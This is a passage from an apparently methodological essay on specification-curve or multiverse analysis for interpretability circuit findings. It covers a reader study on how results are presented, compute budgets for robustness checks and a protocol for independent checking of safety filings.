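This measure is 0 for somebody who ignores the result and 1 for somebody who adopts it completely. It was 0.28 lower for participants who saw several results, and their final guesses were closer to the median of all nine. They also spent 138 seconds longer reading and found the task harder.

The single result was always the lowest or highest of the nine, so the experiment compares a curve with a badly chosen analysis. A typical single result would have misled people less. Seeing several results moved participants' best guesses but hardly widened their plausible ranges, even though showing uncertainty is a large part of a multiverse's purpose. Some participants said they had settled on the median, which is risky because the median depends on which options the researcher listed. One chose the analysis that best fitted their own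 beliefs.

Showing readers nine results seemed to help only slightly more than showing three, and the differences were too uncertain to settle how many to show. A full curve also quickly becomes unreadable. Plotting Mahale's 15,840 specifications across a page 16 centimetres wide would put about 100 dots in every millimetre. Short and colleagues say authors must guide readers through the results instead of leaving them to interpret a plot. For a circuit, it would probably help to show three or four contrasting specifications in full, then the effect of each axis, and to put the complete results in a file that others can search.

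### How much to run

The effort should depend on what people will do with the finding.

A small exploratory paper can include six searches: the main one and five that each change one choice, such as the ablation, the scoring method, the corrupted prompts, the templates or the random sample of prompts. Testing each result with every combination of two metrics, two ablation methods and two thresholds gives 48 specifications. At 2 minutes per search and 2 seconds per test, this takes about 14 minutes. If each search took ten GPU-hours, six would take 60, so it would be reasonable to run only two or three and still do all the tests on each result. The paper should report that most combinations remain untested.

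A headline claim, which other researchers will build on, deserves a preregistered grid and code that somebody else has checked. If a search takes minutes, 200 random combinations of the choices that require a new search take about seven hours, and every metric and threshold can be tried on each. If a search takes ten hours, a fractional design with 32 searches takes 320 GPU-hours and still tests some of the interactions. The authors should also include random circuits of the same size and templates written by an outsider. A claim about a feature also needs several dictionary seeds, even if training them takes more compute than everything else.

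Someone other than the developer should draw up the list of options for a safety filing. Under Mahale's protocol, the filer publishes the rule that turns circuits into statements and reports how many specifications failed under each option. The filer should also name the metric, compare the circuits with random ones of the same size, and include a second implementation of the code.

The number of specifications should depend on how close the result is to the limit. Suppose the limit is a modal share of 80%, and the company must show with 95% confidence that the true share is higher. If the sample share is 85%, about 140 randomly chosen specifications are enough. If it is 82%, the company needs about 1,000. A company that can afford to train a large model can usually afford this, but some methods may be too expensive to run on that model. The filing should name those methods. If the statement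 fails the test, the company should file the disagreement instead.
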